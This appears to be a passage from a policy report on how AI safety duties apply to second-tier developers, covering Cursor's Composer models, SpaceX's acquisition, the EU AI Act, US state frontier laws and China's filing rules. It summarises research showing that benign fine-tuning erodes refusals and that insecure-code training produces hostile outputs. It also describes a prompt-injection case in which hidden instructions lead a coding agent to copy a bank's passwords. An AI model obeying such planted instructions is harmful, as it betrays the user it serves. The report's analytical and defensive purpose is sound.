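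The forum user also quoted a clause in Kimi K2.5's licence that requires a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently. The partnership may have given Cursor different terms. The clause exists to give Moonshot credit, but it would also do more for safety than most open licences do, by telling customers whose model they are using.

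Safety seems to have played little part in Cursor's choice of base model. Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on how well they knew programming, kept track of changes to a file and predicted Cursor's own code, and also considered their efficiency. The evaluation sections of *Composer 2 Technical Report* are also almost entirely about programming. The two tests closest to safety cover whether the model leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question, and how it handles an interruption. The report gives no results on whether the model refuses malicious requests, can attack computer systems or resists hijacking by hidden instructions.

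Moonshot's own tests couldn't fill this gap, because Cursor changed the model so much.

| Model | Terminal-Bench (tasks at a command line) | SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing real software) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base | 47.3% | 65.1% |
| Composer 2 | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | 69.3% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | 80.5% |

The scores for the first three models come from Cursor, and Anthropic reported those for Opus 4.7. The scores measure ordinary programming, so they don't prove that Composer 2.5 is as good at hacking as Opus 4.7. But programming and hacking skills overlap heavily, and Anthropic published a long safety assessment of Opus 4.7, so Composer 2.5 should have had at least a short one.

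During training, Cursor ran each practice session in an isolated virtual machine and sent all internet traffic through a service that restricted it. It also watched for odd behaviour. At one point the model started leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, and Cursor says it occasionally adjusted the rewards to correct such habits. These precautions reduce the risk of an accident in training, but they don't show how the finished model responds to requests from criminals.

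Testing Composer once before release wouldn't be enough either, because Cursor uses its customers' interactions to train the model and releases improved versions several times a day. No outside laboratory could evaluate every version, but Cursor could run a short automated test of refusals and hijacking on each one, since it already evaluates the model automatically during training.

### What changed under SpaceX

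SpaceX, which also owns xAI, completed its purchase of Anysphere on 14 August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). At the end of November it renamed Anysphere's product, Cursor, to Grok Build. In July, before the purchase closed, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that xAI had trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor and that all Cursor plans included it.

The purchase will probably reduce the number of companies involved. Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with xAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that model replaces Composer, one corporate group will train the base model, adapt it and sell the product, which will make responsibility for missing tests clearer. But xAI's record gives little reason to expect better testing. The company failed the AI Safety Index, and it published Grok 4's model card weeks after releasing the model. The Composer page,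 which now carries the Grok Build name, still lists programming benchmarks and no safety tests.

Grok Build also lets customers choose models from Anthropic, Google and several open-weight developers, as AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports. The safeguards can therefore change when a user switches models. Someone whose request Claude refuses might get an answer from an open-weight model in the same window. Anthropic can't prevent this, but SpaceX could by applying its own filter to every model it offers.

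### When a frontier lab hosts the model

A seller that calls a frontier lab's hosted model gets the lab's safeguards without having to do anything. When Cursor compared Composer 2 with OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor scored each blocked task as zero. Some of the blocked requests were probably harmless, since Terminal-Bench is a public test of ordinary technical work.

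A lab's monitoring is less precise in products that other companies build on its model than in its own app. Requests from thousands of people may reach the lab through one business account, so it needs that business's help to identify the person responsible for misuse.

OpenAI also has contracts with developers that use its models. Its agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner, and it moved to do so after SpaceX acquired Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models. It said it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke those terms. OpenAI also said it had a new level of accountability for how people use its forthcoming Astra model.

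OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since its coding tool, Codex, competes with Cursor. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reported on 3 December that OpenAI had extended the deadline and then reversed the decision. Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the new deal brings stronger security and usage protections. If so, OpenAI got those protections from a customer that needed its models. Moonshot has far less leverage over companies that have downloaded Kimi K2.5.

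### How harmless training weakens refusals

A company that trains a model further can make it less safe without meaning to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with two models that had learned to refuse harmful requests, Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers trained both on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers, going through the data once. Before and after this training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the replies.

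| Model | Training data | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The researchers suggested two causes. A model may partly forget its earlier safety training as it learns something new. It may also learn to be more compliant in general, because almost every training example shows someone asking for something and getting it. Adding examples of good refusals to the training data only partly repaired the damage.

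Some harmless training examples weaken a model's refusals far more than others. In 2024 Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson searched ordinary training data for the examples most likely to weaken refusals. After training on just 100 of them, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the damaging examples were lists or mathematics questions, so a company couldn't find them by looking for offensive content.

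Specialist models have the same weakness. In 2024 the security company Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco, tested versions of Llama 2 7B Chat that researchers had adapted for medicine, finance and law. The adapted versions were more than three times as likely as the original to follow jailbreak instructions and over 22 times as likely to produce a harmful response. The second increase may be less serious than it sounds, because the original model very rarely gave harmful responses. Still, a hospital or law firm that chose one of these models for its expertise could easily have missed the change.

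Later work supports the general finding but makes the exact numbers look less reliable. Kathleen Fraser and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), found that trivial changes to the training set-up could produce surprisingly different safety results. One test of one version is therefore weak evidence that a company's training method is safe. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still listed accidental loss of safeguards as a risk of open-weight models, though they gave no new measurements.

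A related experiment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, is especially relevant to coding tools. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave malicious or hostile answers to about 20% of a small set of questions unrelated to programming, while a version trained on secure code didn't. Secure code therefore seems much safer to train on than insecure code, but a company that collects millions of programs will collect some insecure ones.

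None of this proves that Composer refuses less than Kimi K2.5 does. Most of these experiments used older models and much simpler training, and Cursor might have strengthened the refusals. The company could settle the question by giving both models the same few hundred harmful requests and publishing the results.

### The EU's one-third rule

EU law puts certain duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it trained the model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explained when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. It does so if

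compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

The Commission wanted to cover only modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it chose compute as an indicative measure of such changes. The new provider's duties apply only to the modification. If a company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of one of the law's general compute thresholds instead.

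Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit is 10^24 FLOP. A common estimate is that training takes six FLOP per token for each parameter used to process that token. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so a model of that design would reach the limit after about 5.2 trillion tokens of extra training.

| Modification | Added compute (FLOP) | Share of original | New provider? |
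|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens of legal questions | 1.9 × 10^18 | 0.00006% | No |
| 4 trillion tokens of medical text | 7.7 × 10^23 | 26% | No |
| 6 trillion tokens of code | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38% | Yes |
| Training in the same proportion as Composer 2.5 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 567% | Yes |

The last row uses Cursor's statement that its own training accounted for 85% of Composer 2.5's compute, which leaves 15% for the base model. Cursor therefore used 5.7 times as much compute as went into the base model, or 17 times the limit. The ratio doesn't depend on how much compute Moonshot used, although Cursor may count compute differently from the Commission. By its own figures, Cursor would be the provider of Composer 2.5 if it offers the model in the EU, and couldn't treat Moonshot as the only company with duties for it.

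So the rule works well for Cursor, but it would not cover most of the experiments on refusals. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. If the Alpaca data came to about 10 million tokens, the training that raised harmful replies from 0.3% to 16.1% used around 0.0005% of the original compute. A company would have had to train the model for about 67,000 times as long to reach the limit. Conversely, a company could train a model on trillions of tokens of Finnish text and become a provider without making the model noticeably more dangerous.

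Several small modifications can also add up. If one company adds 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP to the model in the example and a second adds the same amount, total compute rises by 60%, but neither company crosses the limit.

The compute rule is practical in that a company can usually work out its compute before it starts training, and thousands of small businesses that fine-tune a model for customer service avoid paperwork meant for model developers. A limit low enough to cover the Alpaca experiment would also cover nearly all of these businesses. It would be better to keep the compute rule for documentation and use different triggers for testing. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, training methods, tools or form of release. For a small fine-tuning job, retesting could mean an afternoon of automated refusal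 tests.

### When a narrow product is safer

Cohere's argument that a model's risks depend on where it is used is right for some products. One example would be a hospital tool that turns doctors' dictation into notes. Only staff can log in, and the tool has no internet access and can only fill in a form. Even if training had removed all the model's refusals, the hospital should spend its budget on testing for wrong doses and leaked records.

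The argument depends on the product having real limits, because a product with a narrow purpose can still have broad abilities. Grok Build is for programmers, but anyone can subscribe. Composer 2 can edit files, run commands and search the web, and 凤凰网 reports that the new version of the tool can manage dozens or even hundreds of agents at once, all of which is useful to an attacker as well.

Restricting who can use a product also doesn't prevent hijacking, because the user is the victim. A programmer at a bank may ask an agent to install free software whose instructions contain a hidden command to copy the bank's passwords. The attack's success depends on how well the model resists such commands and on whether the agent can read the passwords and send them anywhere without asking. Moonshot can't test that combination in advance because it doesn't know which tools each product will have,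 but the seller can. The seller can also require permission before risky actions or block connections to unfamiliar websites, whichever model the customer has chosen.

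## Which developers and models the law covers

Whether a law on severe AI risks covers a developer depends mostly on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Three American states also consider the developer's revenue. China instead regulates services offered to its public, focusing mainly on their content. Other laws cover particular uses, such as companionship, regardless of how small the developer is.

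### The EU's two tiers

The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models in two tiers, which start at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Providers in the lower tier must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses *systemic risk*. Its provider must also test it, reduce severe risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

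The upper limit creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that a model above 10^25 isn't among the most advanced, and the European Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

Two exceptions narrow the lower tier. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose only if it can generate language, images or video, however much compute it used. And a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. GLM-5.3 may not qualify for this exemption, because its licence requires the largest companies to pass a security review before they sell access.

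Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including all three frontier labs, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and the image developer Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

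A company that doesn't sign the EU code of practice still has the same legal duties and must prove by other means that it meets them. In August 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign and that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A signature is therefore weak evidence of careful practice. xAI accepted the code's most demanding chapter but still failed the AI Safety Index, in which Meta ranked fourth without signing any part of the code.

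### How Mistral can sign and publish nothing

Mistral signed all three chapters, yet it had no published safety framework in June 2026. There are three ways in which both facts can be true without a breach of the Code:

1. *The safety chapter may not apply yet.* If none of Mistral's models poses systemic risk, the company has nothing to do under that chapter. Providers without such models may sign it anyway, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
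2. *The framework may be private.* The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text, shows that signatories promise to adopt a framework and notify the EU's AI Office of it. They must confirm it at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The AI Office has to keep what it receives confidential.
3. *The duty to publish is conditional.* Signatories promise a public summary only as far as it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive details. If all of a company's models count as "similarly safe or safer" than ones that have already passed a full assessment, it needn't publish a summary of its framework at all.

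The first explanation is plausible but uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large 2, from 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the limit. But providers have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into line. Mistral Large 3 is newer and uses 41 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, it would have passed 10^25 after about 41 trillion tokens:

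10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.1 × 10^10) ≈ 4.1 × 10^13

Mistral hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used. The AI Office can find out, but a customer or researcher can't tell whether Mistral has a good private framework, a bad one or none.

### What the AI Office can do

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

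The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that these questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the companies. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data.

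The office has few people to use these considerable powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100. Second-tier developers may also get less attention while the most visible accidents happen at other companies. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about safety incidents.

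Uuk also describes an open letter in which three non-profits and their supporters point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. A developer whose model's training compute is near 10^25 FLOP reports the figure that determines whether it must do months of extra work. The non-profits and their supporters ask the EU to build the capacity to check such figures.

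### California, New York and Illinois

The three states use almost the same tests. A *frontier developer* has trained a broad, adaptable model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so while SpaceX owns xAI, xAI can't avoid this category on the basis of its own revenue alone.

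| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Main difference | First of the three | The state's financial regulator can write further rules | Large developers need an independent audit every year from 2028 |

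The definitions and dates for New York come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and those for Illinois from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

California's law shows how much depends on the revenue test. Every frontier developer, large or not, has to:

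- publish basic information with each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- refrain from punishing staff who report serious dangers.

Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. They have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, disclose how far outsiders were involved in those assessments, and report to the state on risks from models they use internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

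These are close to the promises companies made voluntarily in Seoul, but California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The fines apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would break the law by failing to report an incident but face no civil penalty under SB 53.

New York's law was stricter at first. The original version set its threshold by training cost ($100 million) rather than by revenue, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The legislature adopted California's tests in amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the same amendments cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

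Illinois, by contrast, requires audits, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. An auditor with access to internal records could check things that published documents can't show, such as whether a company ran the tests its framework calls for. But the audit requirement applies only to companies that already have to publish the most.

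### Federal attempts to override the states

No federal statute has overridden these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes federal attempts to do so. An executive order in December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state laws.

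Congress can preempt state AI laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill proposed in June by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are mostly what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI.

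In November Trahan called instead for a federal law that would set a minimum and leave stricter state laws in place. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes such a law more likely than it was in the summer, though any bill would still need the president's signature.

### China's filing system

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. A company whose app calls a model that another company has already filed can usually register through a simpler process.

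The rules have no compute or revenue test, so a small start-up with a popular chatbot has the same basic duties as Alibaba. The duties come from offering a service, and the rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. It therefore isn't clear that publishing a model's weights would by itself trigger the duties.

The main technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but developers have a strong reason to follow it because it sets out what a security assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

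- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and also terrorism and pornography;
- discrimination;
- commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets;
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy;
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need high reliability, such as medical advice.

A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses anything remotely political.

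These tests have numerical limits, which is more than Western laws require. But they measure whether a model produces forbidden content and don't test whether it could help design a pathogen or take over a company's network. A model could do well on them and still complete a harmful hacking task. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership.

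The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* comes closer to the frontier labs' concerns. A national standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre published it in September 2025. It covers the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as well as AI systems that escape human control. It also deals with risks from open-source models and recommends ways to shut systems down in an emergency. However, it is guidance, with no enforceable duties or penalties. It could become more important if the committee turns parts of it into standards that regulators use to review filings.

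### Five developers

The table applies these tests to four companies and a non-profit. The compute figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Evo 2 come from applying the six-FLOP rule to the developers' own numbers. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The Financial Times reported Mistral's revenue and CNBC reported Cohere's, both in early 2026. The figure for Character.AI is what its chief executive expected in 2025.

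| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Annual revenue | EU AI Act | State frontier laws | China's filing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 3.3 × 10^24. V4 Pro: uncertain | Unknown | General-purpose duties; systemic-risk duties uncertain | Probably none | Apply to its public chatbot |
| Mistral | Large 2: about 2 × 10^25. Large 3: unknown | Running at over $400 million | General-purpose duties; systemic-risk duties possible | Probably none | Only if it serves the Chinese public |
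| Cohere | Unknown | About $240 million | General-purpose duties; systemic-risk duties uncertain | Probably none | Only if it serves the Chinese public |
| Arc Institute (Evo 2) | 2.2 × 10^24 | Not relevant below 10^26 FLOP | No general-purpose duties, because the model writes DNA | None | Unlikely to apply |
| Character.AI | Unknown | About $50 million | Must tell users that they are talking to AI; model duties uncertain | Probably none | Only if it serves the Chinese public |

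None of the five clearly has to publish a safety framework anywhere. "Probably none" is a fairly safe judgement for the state laws, because their threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 30 times the compute DeepSeek used for V3, though only DeepSeek knows the total for V4 Pro. The EU column is much less certain, because outsiders can't tell whether three of the best-known second-tier developers are subject to the law's most important duties.

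Because of the EU's one-third rule for modified models, Character.AI's position depends partly on whose models it uses and how much it trains them.

### Laws aimed at uses

Character.AI has few duties under the laws on powerful models, but California's SB 243 was written for products like it. Since January 2026, companies that run companion chatbots have had to make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a child, they must remind the child to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Illinois's frontier law gives individuals no right to sue, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

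China's 2026 interim measures on human-like AI services have a similar purpose. Providers must look for signs of emotional dependence, intervene when a user is in danger and give children extra protection. The December 2025 draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a security assessment for services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A threshold based on users suits companion apps better than one based on compute, because it reflects how many people are at risk.

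The EU's rules on how AI is used also apply to companies of every size. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI, and AI-generated images, video and audio have needed labels and machine-readable marks, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. A new EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual content without the subject's consent, took effect the same day, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The ban came almost a year after the Grok scandal. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

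These laws work well for the harms they target because each harm is easy to identify and happens in a particular product. They work poorly when nobody runs the product for other people. For example, someone who generates abuse images with a private copy of an open-weight model is committing a crime, but no operator exists to add labels or answer a complaint.

The table shows no equivalent for biological design tools. President Biden's 2023 order on AI provided a modest one until January 2025. It set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. Training Evo 2 took more than 20 times the biological threshold, but Arc released the model a few weeks after the order ended.

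### The case for exempting small developers

The best reason to exempt small developers is that weak models can't do much harm, while annual audits could put the company behind an office assistant out of business. Heavy rules could also leave only the largest companies able to compete, which would give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google even more influence over the technology. The EU safety chapter's drafters assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it.

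The cost argument is much stronger for the EU's limit than for the American one. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run would cost $5.6 million at rental prices for its chips. At the same cost per operation, a run at the EU's limit of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million, and one at the American limit of 10^26 about $170 million. A company with $17 million to spend on training may have only a few dozen employees and good reason to want the simpler rules that the Code allows for small and medium-sized firms. A company that can spend $170 million on one model can afford to write a safety framework, but the states exempt it if its revenue is below $500 million, even if it has raised billions from investors.

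A developer's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are, though it is a sensible guide to how large a fine should be. An open-weight model can spread widely while earning its developer almost nothing.

Low compute is also becoming a less reliable sign of low capability. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters per token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GLM-5.3 is almost the same size. If its original training took a similar amount of compute, later training would have had to add nearly half as much again to reach the EU's limit of 10^25. So GLM-5.3, the openly available model that did best in Irregular's simulated attacks, may be below that limit and is very probably far below the American one. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk, which would be a good use of that power.

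Lowering the compute limits would cover many harmless models. It would also work badly for biology, where some of the riskiest tools are small. Even Biden's threshold of 10^23 operations would have covered Evo 2, whose developers excluded dangerous viruses and tested the result, but missed many smaller models with no documented safeguards.

A better rule would reserve the expensive duties for the few developers whose models do well on dangerous tasks, and identify those developers with cheap tests. METR's template for developers behind the frontier already works this way. For example, every developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP could run a short set of biology and hacking tests and publish the scores. Developers would still score their own models, as they do now, but anyone could check the results for an open-weight model.

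There is some evidence that legal duties affect what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. All five already had frameworks, so the laws are not the only cause. But the four companies in the Index without a framework, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral, have no clear legal duty to publish one.

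The easiest improvement would be to require developers to publish their training compute. They already know the figure, at least roughly, and could report it in one line of a model card. Mistral's customers could then see whether the company has any obligations under the safety chapter it signed.
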